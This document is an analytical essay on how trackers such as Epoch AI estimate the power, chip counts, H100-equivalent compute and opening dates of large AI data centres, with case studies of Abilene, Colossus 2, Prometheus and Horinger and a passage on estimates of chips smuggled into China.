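The overheads matter less. In its models of whole companies, Epoch AI lets the IT overhead vary from about 1.00 to 1.35 instead of fixing it at 1.14, which would put the estimate of 239,000 chips between 202,000 and 273,000. Conventions also differ between datasets. An older dataset on GPU clusters, described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, calculates power with a single multiplier of 1.82 for everything in the system apart from the chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so this gives 1,274 watts per chip, 12% less than the newer method. Dividing a cluster's power from one dataset by the watts per chip from the other would introduce a new error.

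#### Two ways to be wrong by a factor of two

Nvidia's product names make chip counts ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 server holds 72 B200s, or 36 superchips. So "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 B200s or 100,000. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean 50,000 B200s, but it cross-checks each case.

A building's power capacity is a good check on its reported chip count. Each building at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 103 MW of IT power, and 100,000 chips of this generation would need about 209 MW. "50,000 GB200s" in one building must therefore mean 50,000 chips rather than 100,000.

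Chip speeds can also cause errors. Nvidia's data sheets normally give the speed "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic. This is double the speed that applies to most uses. The H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second, which Epoch AI halves before using it as the baseline for comparing chips. An analyst who halved the H100's figure but not the newer chip's would count every new chip as about five H100s.

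### How well have the power estimates held up?

Abilene is the best-documented case. Epoch AI found six sources for the site's power, some direct reports and others results from its cooling and chip models, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. The analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure instead of the middle of the range, about 165 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the low and high ends would mean about 380,000 and 520,000 chips across the site's eight buildings.

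Later evidence supported the lower figure. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings had 618 MW between them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, that is 103 MW each and matches what the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 144 MW of facility power per building, within about 2% of the estimate. Oracle and Crusoe may have been quoting the same design document, so their figures shouldn't count as two confirmations. But both companies worked on the building, so they know its design capacity better than anyone using satellite images. We can't tell from their figures how many chips Oracle installed.

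Epoch AI's record on cooling estimates at other sites is good but less conclusive than it looks. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the cooling model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that value. The errors were larger at first, but the analysts then tuned the model partly to those same reference values, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new sites. The product specifications also allow for errors of up to a factor of two. For a new site, the factor of 1.4, which covers about 71% to 140% of the estimate, is a safer guide than the 77–118% range.

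No such factor covers misidentified equipment. Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. The analysts realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned the units were air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original result.

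The analysts caught that error because they knew roughly how much power a building of that size could hold. If they had first checked the plans of MISO, the regional grid operator, they might have accepted the wrong figure. MISO was planning 1,480 MW of load for Microsoft in the same town, which almost exactly matched that figure but was for more than one building.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings and called the site's power estimates "somewhat more speculative" than its other estimates. By July 2026 the projection was 2,263 MW of IT power for eleven buildings, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Microsoft had changed its design in the meantime, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was error. Readers would have learned more from a range around the 3.3 GW than from the word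 "speculative".

Some errors come from counting the wrong buildings. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a cut in the estimated planned size of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. An industry expert had told the analysts that five of the data centres didn't hold the 129,000 H100s the analysts had assumed, and that a tent on the site wasn't for AI.

### When the chips are a guess

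Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much of an estimate can depend on the chip type. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes the zone with few cooling towers as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. It then uses the cooling model to estimate that four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 MW of IT power.

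Nobody outside has published a list of the chips. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus uses servers designed mainly for large AI models, and Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. They estimated that the three buildings then running held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each counted as 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 older 910B chips. They put the total at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

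Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the entry for the site, also assumes that these buildings have the same share of racks in use as the whole Horinger New Area, reported at about 76%, because the analysts had no figure for the buildings themselves. Multiplying the power by that share gives about 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three that were running. Dividing 81,000 H100e by the 286 MW in the article would give far too little compute per megawatt, because the two figures cover different buildings and rest on different assumptions about empty racks.

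If the same 170 MW ran GB200-generation chips, it would support about 206,000 H100e, so the chip type changes the answer by a factor of 2.5. Huawei is very unlikely to have filled its own flagship site with Nvidia's chips, so most of the doubt is about which Ascend chips are there and how many racks are full. That doubt still makes the interval wider than doubt about power alone would. Cottier and Bye also checked that the site's share of all the 910Cs sold, about 11%, was plausible. This is a useful check on the size of the count but a weak one on the chip type, because they had inferred the type from the same sales estimates.

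The site entry lists 81,000 H100e without the interval given in the article. Readers who consult only the database can't tell that this figure is much less certain than others, such as Abilene's.

The headline comparison was that Horinger had about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, or less than a tenth. Counting only the uncertainty in Horinger's estimate, its share ranges from about 3% to 12%, so "less than a tenth" was likely but not certain. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which makes Horinger's share about 5.5%. On any of these figures, China's big site is far smaller than Colossus 2.

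#### Revisions show what moves the number

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, contains several cases in which analysts revised their estimate of a site's chips but barely changed their estimate of its power. The clearest is Huawei's campus in Wuhu, where on 6 November 2026 they cut the compute estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e and the power estimate from 199 to 197 MW.

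| Chips at Wuhu | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 100,700 | 22,800 |
| Ascend 910B | none | 33,300 |
| Ascend 950PR | none | 33,100 |
| Nvidia H20 | none | 83,600 |
| **Total chips** | **100,700** | **172,800** |
| **H100e** | **97,000** | **53,000** |

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by 72% but lowered the estimated compute by 45%, so a headline could have reported that the site had grown or that it had shrunk. The old H100e figure was 1.8 times the new one, a larger error than the factor of 1.4 allowed for power.

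A guess about the owner can have the same effect. In October 2026 the analysts listed Meta as the "speculative" owner of the chips at a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In the same revision they replaced some of the projected Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, with current B300s, and the projection fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. If they inferred the chip type from the owner, as they often do, the 1.4 million difference depends on a guess about Meta.

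### Totals for whole companies

OpenAI has rented compute from several cloud companies, and nobody has listed all the buildings, so Epoch AI starts from the total capacity OpenAI disclosed, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and converts it using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. The Monte Carlo model has five uncertain inputs.

| Input | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 GW | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
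| Adjustment in case the 1.9 GW is facility power | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Delay between Nvidia's sale and OpenAI's use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |

The installation delay affects the estimate because newer chips do more work per watt. If chips take longer to install, fewer of OpenAI's 2025 additions were newer chips. Together, the inputs produce the published median of 1.74 million H100e and its 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

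The low end of the interval comes largely from uncertainty about whether OpenAI's gigawatts measure IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power, in which case the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Dividing 1.74 million by the middle of that range gives about 1.27 million, close to the bottom of the interval. If OpenAI confirmed that it meant IT power, the low end would rise considerably and the high end would stay about where it is. Readers can see this only because the analysts published their inputs.

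#### Does agreement between methods count as support?

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It worked out the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided that rate by the hourly price of renting a chip.

| Date | From power (H100e) | From spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
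| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The 2025 figures differ by only 6%, but either could be off by more than that. With ranges this wide, two independent estimates would typically differ by about 20%, so the close match is partly luck. The 2024 figures, from the same two methods, were about 30% apart.

The agreement between the two methods provides more support the more independent their errors are. If the errors were entirely independent, an analyst could combine the estimates and narrow the 2025 interval to roughly 1.4 to 2.1 million, but if the same assumptions drove both, combining them would add nothing. The main inputs are quite different. One method needs a price per chip-hour and the other needs watts per chip, so a mistake about rental prices would not affect the power estimate.

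But the power and spending methods probably both leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, so their agreement is no evidence that leaving them out is right. Both also express the result in H100e, and neither can show whether that is the right measure of what OpenAI can do. If the two sets of figures come from the same people at OpenAI, an error by those people could affect both. Epoch AI cautiously publishes the power estimate with its original interval instead of narrowing it.

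Anthropic's total is harder to support. The estimate of 1.19 million H100e starts from 1.4 GW, a figure from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI sent its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year or rented cheaper chips, or that the two figures used different accounting. It allows for 1.0 to 1.9 GW. By contrast, changing the assumed share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80% moves the estimate by only 15%. An analyst trying to improve the estimate should therefore work on the power figure rather than the chip mix.

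Estimates for different sites can also depend on one another through the databases. Epoch AI derives xAI's chip holdings from its analysis of xAI's data centres, and uses its dataset of chip owners to infer the chips at other sites. If it then used xAI's holdings to infer the chips at an xAI site, the check would succeed whatever was in the building. To avoid this, the analysts use only the parts of the ownership data that don't come from the sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as a form of independent verification. The images are independent of company announcements unless an analyst has used an announcement to decide what they show.

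### What the tracked sites leave out

Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It divided the sum of its site estimates by a total derived from its separate estimate of chip sales, so errors in either affect the percentage. Chips smuggled into China would lower the percentage slightly.

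If the tracked sites held 10 million H100e, the world total would be about 22 million, but it could be anywhere from 13 million to 33 million. "The tracked sites hold about half the world's AI compute" is a fair summary of the 46% estimate, but it leaves out the possibility that they hold less than a third or more than three-quarters.

A site's chance of being in the database depends on its size, location and opening date, so it can differ from the overall coverage. The analysts look for large sites first, and a 1 GW site is much more likely to appear in the news than a 50 MW one. They accept smaller sites outside the United States to balance the coverage, and mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024. Dividing a company's tracked compute by 0.46 would therefore overestimate the total for a company that puts nearly everything in a few giant campuses, and underestimate it for one with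 hundreds of small sites.

Analysts also cannot fill the gap from national totals of data centre power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count for SemiAnalysis is over 24 GW in more than 1,000 facilities. That total covers data centres in general, so converting it into H100e at Abilene's rate would count ordinary web servers as AI chips.

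### Which unit to use

The ranking of the largest sites depends on the unit, as the figures that Epoch AI published in late November 2026 show.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | about 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
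| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | about 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | about 1,210 |

New Carlisle is the second-largest site by power but the third-largest by compute, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less 8-bit work per watt. Growth rates also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has been doubling every ten months in power and every seven months in H100e.

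**Power** is the right unit for questions about electricity grids, turbines, permits and emissions, and analysts should always say whether they mean IT power or facility power. The 99 sites in the database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave its main figures in facility power, so a reader who compares them with today's IT figures could wrongly conclude that a site had shrunk by about a quarter. Capacity also overstates consumption, because these sites use only about 60–80% of their capacity on average.

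Chips are the right unit for questions about purchases, deliveries and export licences, or when a company has disclosed a chip count. The analyst should name the chip and say whether a GB200 counts as one chip or two.

H100e is the right unit for comparing sites or companies that use different chips. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that peak speed alone is an incomplete measure of compute. An H100e figure should therefore come with the chip type, the power and a note on whether the analyst knows the chip or inferred it. When Epoch AI had to guess such details in its older dataset, it lowered the value in a "Certainty" field and explained why in a note.

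When there is room, it is best to state an estimate first in the unit closest to the evidence. For a site where analysts counted cooling units, that unit is power. Readers who disagree about which chip the site uses can then redo the conversion from power themselves.

### Which range, and how many digits

Trackers should give a 90% interval for every site estimate, because they already use 90% intervals for company totals and coverage. The factor of 1.4 is an 80% range, and readers who see both in one report will compare them as if they were the same. If errors in power follow a bell curve on a log scale, the equivalent 90% range is a factor of about 1.54. For an estimate of 500 MW, this widens the range from 357–700 MW to 325–770 MW.

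The interval also has to include doubt about the chips. If an analyst gives an 80% chance that the 500 MW site holds GB200-generation chips and a 20% chance that it holds H100s, the median falls from 605,000 to about 560,000 H100e. The 90% interval becomes 290,000 to 910,000. Without the doubt about the chips it would be 390,000 to 930,000, so a one-in-five chance of the older type lowers the bottom of the range by about a quarter and hardly changes the top. The analyst could write:

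"We estimate that the site has about 500 MW of IT power (90% interval 325–770 MW), based on its cooling equipment. Nobody has disclosed which chips it uses. We think there is an 80% chance that they are GB200-generation, which would mean about 600,000 H100e, and a 20% chance that they are H100s, which would mean about 340,000. Our overall median is 560,000 H100e (90% interval 290,000–910,000)."

If there is room for only one sentence, it should be the last one.

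Ranges for totals need more care than ranges for single sites. Suppose an analyst adds up ten equal sites, each uncertain by a factor of 1.54. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is uncertain by only about 15%. If the same cooling model makes every estimate too high, the errors don't cancel, and the total is still uncertain by a factor of 1.54. Real sites share some errors but not others, so trackers shouldn't publish a total with a narrow range unless they can say which errors the sites share.

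Two significant figures are enough for any estimate based on cooling equipment or an inferred chip. Rounding to two figures changes a number by at most 5%, far less than the uncertainty about power. Rounding to one figure can change it by a third, as when 149,000 becomes 100,000. Prometheus, at 770,000 H100e, and Fairwater Atlanta, at 769,000, should both be stated as "about 770,000", without ranking one above the other. Huawei's Horinger site should be stated as "about 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000–140,000)".

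A disclosed figure, such as Oracle's 618 MW, should be left unrounded and attributed to the company, because rounding would make it harder for readers to find the source and see that the figure is six times 103. Analysts should also keep unrounded numbers in their spreadsheets so that rounding errors don't build up when someone adds 99 sites together.

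## How should analysts state when a site will be running?

A chip count also depends on its date, because trackers count only buildings they think are running. But a data centre has no single opening day. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, "online" could refer to any of five milestones, which fell between 2024 and November 2026.

| Meaning of "online" | What an outsider can see | When it happened at Abilene |
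|---|---|---|
| Power connected | Substations, gas turbines, heat in infrared video | By 2024 for the first two buildings |
| Building finished | Roof, cooling units, cars parked where trucks used to be | About September 2025 for Building 1 |
| First chips running | Little, apart from company announcements | Between June 2025, when the first racks arrived, and September |
| At least 80% of the chips usable | Usually nothing without a company statement | About September 2025 for Building 1, December for Building 2 |
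| Full planned capacity | The last building's completion, or a company statement | November 2026, by estimate |

Companies use "live" and "delivered" to mean different things. Crusoe, which is developing the Stargate site at Abilene, announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was "live", but Epoch AI thinks Building 2 took until late December. Vantage has promised to deliver a building at another Stargate site in late 2026, meaning that it will hand an empty building to the tenant. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said that it had delivered six buildings to its customer, and Epoch AI assumed this meant the chips were installed and ready.

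The order of the milestones also varies. At Abilene, an existing substation could power the first two buildings before they were finished. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which houses many of its chips in large tents, power came last. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, an infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 showed hot roof vents on four of the six southern tents. About 69% of the adjacent gas plant's capacity was running, which fits four of the six tents being in use. Another twelve tents to the north looked complete, but their power plants were not ready. A daylight satellite photograph would have shown 18 finished tents without showing that only four were running.

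### Two definitions from one tracker

Epoch AI defines "first operational" differently in two of its datasets. For its chart of how fast companies build data centres, it looks for the first sign of live electrical load, or for a finished building with its cooling and power in place. By default it assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the equipment is missing. In its older dataset of GPU clusters, a cluster is operational once someone could run a workload on at least 80% of it. Epoch AI normally uses the first date for which it has confirmation, which it says is often a few months after the true date.

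The rule for buildings can give a date that is too early, and the rule for clusters usually gives one that is too late. Someone who took start dates from the buildings dataset and opening dates from the clusters dataset would therefore overstate how long companies take to build.

The 150-day default is also only a rough average. The last of Buildings 8–11 at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a roof on 10 May 2025, but Epoch AI lists the group as operational from 23 December, more than seven months later. One of the northern tents at Prometheus had a roof by October 2025, but the turbines meant to power it still weren't running in early September 2026.

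### Colossus 2 and the first gigawatt

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2, the second of Elon Musk's data centres in Memphis, would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. xAI projected that the site would get there within 12 months of starting construction, faster than any other site Epoch AI tracked. Some evidence pointed to a later date. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by SemiAnalysis, had reported in September that Solaris, which supplies xAI's gas turbines, expected to have just over 1.1 GW of them fully running by the second quarter of 2027, including those at Colossus 1. Grid power could fill only part of the gap.

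On 17 January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster. A day later *Musk's company is the first in the world*, an article by Ткаченко on a Ukrainian business site, cited Epoch AI's analysts as saying that xAI had passed 1 GW. It also listed seven 35 MW gas turbines at the site, or 245 MW in total. The article may have credited Epoch AI with confirming the milestone because Epoch AI's published forecast already showed the site passing 1 GW within weeks.

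On 19 January Epoch AI contradicted Musk in a post on X. Its analysis, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, estimated the site's cooling capacity at about 350 MW. Epoch AI wrote that Colossus 2 was running but "likely won't reach 1 GW of power until May", and that the site couldn't cool the advertised 550,000 chips at full power even in winter.

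SpaceX, which had bought xAI by then, later described the site in its share-offering documents. The documents list about 110,000 processors and 210 MW for the first cluster, 110,000 and 220 MW for the second, and at least 220,000 and over 400 MW for the next expansion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now uses these figures. Epoch AI takes SpaceX's "compute power" to mean the power of the chip servers, excluding other IT equipment.

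| Date in Epoch AI's record | Server power, adding up SpaceX's figures | IT power in the record | Facility power, if 1.4 times IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

On these figures, Colossus 2 had about a third of a gigawatt when Musk made his claim, even by the more generous measure. Adding Colossus 1's 340 MW of IT power would bring the two sites' facility power to only about 810 MW. Musk may have meant the size of the finished site. SpaceX's definition of "gigawatt-scale" covers facilities "designed to" use about a gigawatt or more, so a site can meet it before it has any chips. Readers of a post announcing the first gigawatt cluster would be unlikely to assume that definition.

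Musk's statements about the site weren't all unreliable. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI had relied partly on his earlier statement that 110,000 of the chips were operational, a figure that agrees with the prospectus. Analysts should therefore judge each of a company's claims separately and consider what happens to the company if a claim is false. Investors can sue over false figures in a prospectus, so those figures deserve more weight than a post on X.

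Epoch AI's record in this case is mixed. It published a correction within two days, using evidence that xAI could not easily hide. Its new forecast of May was close, since its current figures put the crossing between 6 April and 15 June. But its February forecast had been too close to xAI's own schedule.

The agreement between the current record and SpaceX's filing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each IT figure in the table is SpaceX's server power multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual IT overhead, so the two sets of numbers would match regardless of what was installed. The independent checks for June are Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment, about 850 MW, and from the power supply, about 900 MW. Both are a little below 946 MW but would still put the site above 1 GW of facility power.

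If Musk meant a gigawatt of IT power, his claim took much longer to come true. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November. By the end of that month, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW.

### How the November 2025 forecasts turned out

Epoch AI said that five sites, including Colossus 2, would "likely" pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. Its site records now give IT power, which has to be converted to facility power for a fair comparison with those forecasts. Epoch AI's default is to multiply IT power by 1.2 at a large cloud company's site and by 1.4 at any other, so 1 GW of facility power corresponds to about 833 MW of IT power at the former and 714 MW at the latter.

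| Site | Forecast month | What Epoch AI now records (IT power) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 626 MW in December 2025, 910 MW from 23 March 2026 | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 490 MW on 6 April, 946 MW on 15 June | One to four months late |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | 636 MW from 14 June, the full planned size | Will not reach 1 GW on current plans |
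| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 471 MW on 31 August, 676 MW projected for 30 November | Now expected between January and July 2027 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 618 MW on 10 September, 824 MW estimated for 1 November | About three months late, if the estimate is right |

None of the five sites had passed 1 GW by the end of the forecast month. Three probably passed it within the year, which fits the word "likely" reasonably well, but the month forecasts were poor. Five forecasts are too few to show much about calibration, particularly because sites competing for the same turbines, chips and electricians tend to be late together.

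The Fayetteville forecast was wrong about the site's size. Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, gives a planned IT power of 636 MW, or about 760 to 890 MW of facility power. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be their tenant. No date would have been right for a milestone that isn't in the plan, so a forecast needs to include the chance that the milestone is never reached.

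This comparison also tests Epoch AI's earlier estimates against its later ones. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that five of the site's buildings were running by 23 March, based on about how long earlier buildings took from a similar state. The latest company confirmation in that record is from October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running.

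#### When a forecast turns into a fact

A site's "current" power in the database is the most recent value as of today's date, according to Epoch AI's field guide. The timelines contain projections as well as observations, so a projection can become the current figure simply because its date has passed. On 2 October, Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would have 676 MW on 30 November, once two gas plants were fully running. At the end of November, it listed the site at 676 MW. A reader of the overview can't tell whether analysts had confirmed the figure by then.

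The 824 MW figure for Abilene has the same weakness. Oracle confirmed six of the eight buildings in September and gave no date for the other two. The analysts judged that Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. They assumed that Building 3 started running in April, seven months later, and added seven months to March to get 1 November. But elsewhere in the same record they moved Building 3's start to 23 May, which would have moved the date for the last two buildings to mid-November. The difference is only about two and a half weeks, but it shows how an old assumption can remain in a later estimate. A tracker can avoid the larger problem by labelling such figures "projected, not yet confirmed" until new evidence arrives, even after the projected date has passed.

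### Abilene's missing 0.3 GW

Two of Epoch AI's figures for Abilene appear to conflict. Its 17 April 2026 report on the Stargate sites put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW and illustrated it with a satellite image from 24 March. Epoch AI's database now gives 288 MW for 24 March.

Both figures are facility power, not IT power, and they differ because they cover different numbers of buildings. At about 144 MW each, four buildings come to roughly 0.6 GW and two come to 288 MW. In April the analysts counted Buildings 3 and 4 as running. From the same image, they now think those two were probably still starting up, because the buildings looked complete but had fewer cars outside than Buildings 1 and 2.

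On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was already operational at Abilene, which matches the IT power of two buildings. In response, Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 GW the next day. It now expected the site to reach 0.6 GW in late May and to be completed in the fourth quarter of 2026 instead of the third. It explained the changes in a dated note under the article, which is good practice. However, the text above the note still described an estimated four of the eight buildings as operational, beside the new figure of 0.3 GW.

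The satellite image was accurate and the analysts identified the buildings correctly, but they assumed that the chips in every finished building were running, which doubled their estimate. If they had written "four buildings look finished, and we think there is a 60% chance that all four are running", Oracle's post would have resolved an uncertainty they had already stated instead of contradicting their published estimate.

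### How often do schedules slip?

A widely repeated claim in 2026 was that half of the US data centre capacity due that year would be delayed or cancelled. It came from a Bloomberg article of 1 April that used data from the research firm Sightline Climate. Sightline expected about 12 GW to open in 2026 and counted only about 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute both numbers in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They say that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, and that Sightline's list overrepresents speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026.

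Over the previous six months, the firm's forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centres by less than 5%. These are the firm's figures for its own product, which competes with the estimates it criticises. A stable total also doesn't mean that individual sites were on time, because early and late sites can cancel out. The firm was writing in June, so its forecasts could still prove wrong in the second half of the year.

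Their individual cases are more useful, because they set promised dates beside satellite images and filings.

- **Nebius, New Jersey.** In March 2025 the developer promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In mid-December about 25 MW had power. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of four, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.
- **Core Scientific, Texas.** The company first planned to begin delivering capacity to its customer CoreWeave by mid-2025, then promised 250 MW by the end of the year. Images from late October showed several buildings with no chillers.
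- **Cloudburst, Texas.** The developer announced 50 MW for the third quarter of 2026 and later moved it to the fourth. By June nobody had started on the building's shell.

Two other sites have changed plans as well as dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be complete in September 2027, but it now says the second quarter of 2028. On 6 November 2026, it listed Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 1,632 MW with completion in 2028. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 2,064 MW for the fourth quarter of 2029. "Full planned capacity" is a poor milestone for a forecast unless the analyst states it in megawatts, because a company can postpone the date just by enlarging the plan.

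#### One site, four dates

Informed sources give very different dates for the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The public schedule had it operating in the fourth quarter of 2026. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI expects the whole 1,750 MW campus to be complete in 2028, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

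Their reason is the pipeline that would supply gas for the campus to generate its own electricity. New Mexico's land office refused to let it cross state land. The federal energy regulator opened a full review in May 2026, and the pipeline company said in sworn filings that it had no viable alternative route. Oracle had already replaced its planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same gas.

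Averaging these dates would give a forecast that nobody believes, because the start date depends mostly on whether the gas arrives by the middle of 2027 or much later. An analyst should give a probability and a date for each case.

The evidence suggests that a large site already under construction usually opens a few months late, and that one still waiting for a permit or a pipeline can be years late. It doesn't support a general percentage, because people mostly analyze forecasts that went wrong. Published schedules, like the forecasts behind the missile gap, tend to describe what a builder could do if nothing got in the way.

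### Three dates instead of one

A range of dates is more useful than a single date such as "Q4 2028", which leaves out how late the site might be. A site can usually be late by more than it can be early. A crew can finish a few weeks ahead of schedule, but a missing transformer or a lawsuit can delay a site by a year. Readers also need different parts of the range. A grid operator has to be ready for the earliest plausible date, while a lender cares about the latest.

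Analysts can give the dates by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the site will have reached a milestone. All three dates should refer to the same named milestone, and analysts should state how many megawatts or chips it requires.

Epoch AI projects that Buildings 19–32 at New Carlisle will be operational on 17 March 2028. It got this date by starting from May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, and adding one year and ten months, the time Buildings 1–16 took from a similar stage. But its entry for 3 June 2026 describes the same land as bare, with no foundations. If that entry is right, the count should start later. Either way, the method can't support a forecast precise to the day.

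The November 2025 forecasts give a rough idea of how much to lengthen a forecast wait. Counting each forecast wait from the day of publication to the middle of the forecast month, and going by Epoch AI's current dates, the wait was about 1.4 times as long as forecast at Abilene, 1.9 times at New Carlisle, 2.2 times at Colossus 2 and at least 2.3 times at Prometheus. Abilene had the smallest ratio and the longest forecast wait of the forecasts that eventually came true, so 1.4 seems a fair central multiplier for a forecast more than a year ahead, and 2.2 a cautious upper one.

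From early December 2026 to 17 March 2028 is about 15 months. Stretching that by 1.4 gives September 2028, and by 2.2 gives September 2029. For the early end, January 2028 allows for Amazon building faster now that it is repeating a design. An analyst could then write:

"We count Buildings 19–32 at New Carlisle (about 890 MW of IT power) as running when at least 80% of their planned chips can run a workload. As of December 2026, we think there is a 90% chance that Amazon will complete these buildings roughly as planned. If it does, we give a 10% chance that they will be running by January 2028, a 50% chance by September 2028 and a 90% chance by September 2029. We based these dates on how long earlier buildings took and on how late other large sites have been."

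The 90% is a judgement, and another analyst might say 75%. Stating it separately from the dates keeps the chance of cancellation visible. A reader can multiply the two figures (0.9 × 0.5) to get a 45% overall chance that the buildings will be running by September 2028.

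## What is lost when a compute estimate is quoted?

Few readers of a news story or a congressional letter open the estimate it quotes, so if the shortened version leaves out the range or unit, most never learn it. Such omissions are especially likely with estimates of chip smuggling, because the ranges are very wide and people in politics want a single number.

### From allegations to 660,000

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The analysts estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers in China.

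| Route | Evidence | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing on the way to their declared buyers | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | Press reports on the number of sellers in China and the size of their orders | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | A weighted average, with more weight on diversion | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

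The analysts listed twelve alleged cases of diversion, totaling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The other involves about 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it checked on Megaspeed, the Singapore company with disputed ties to China.

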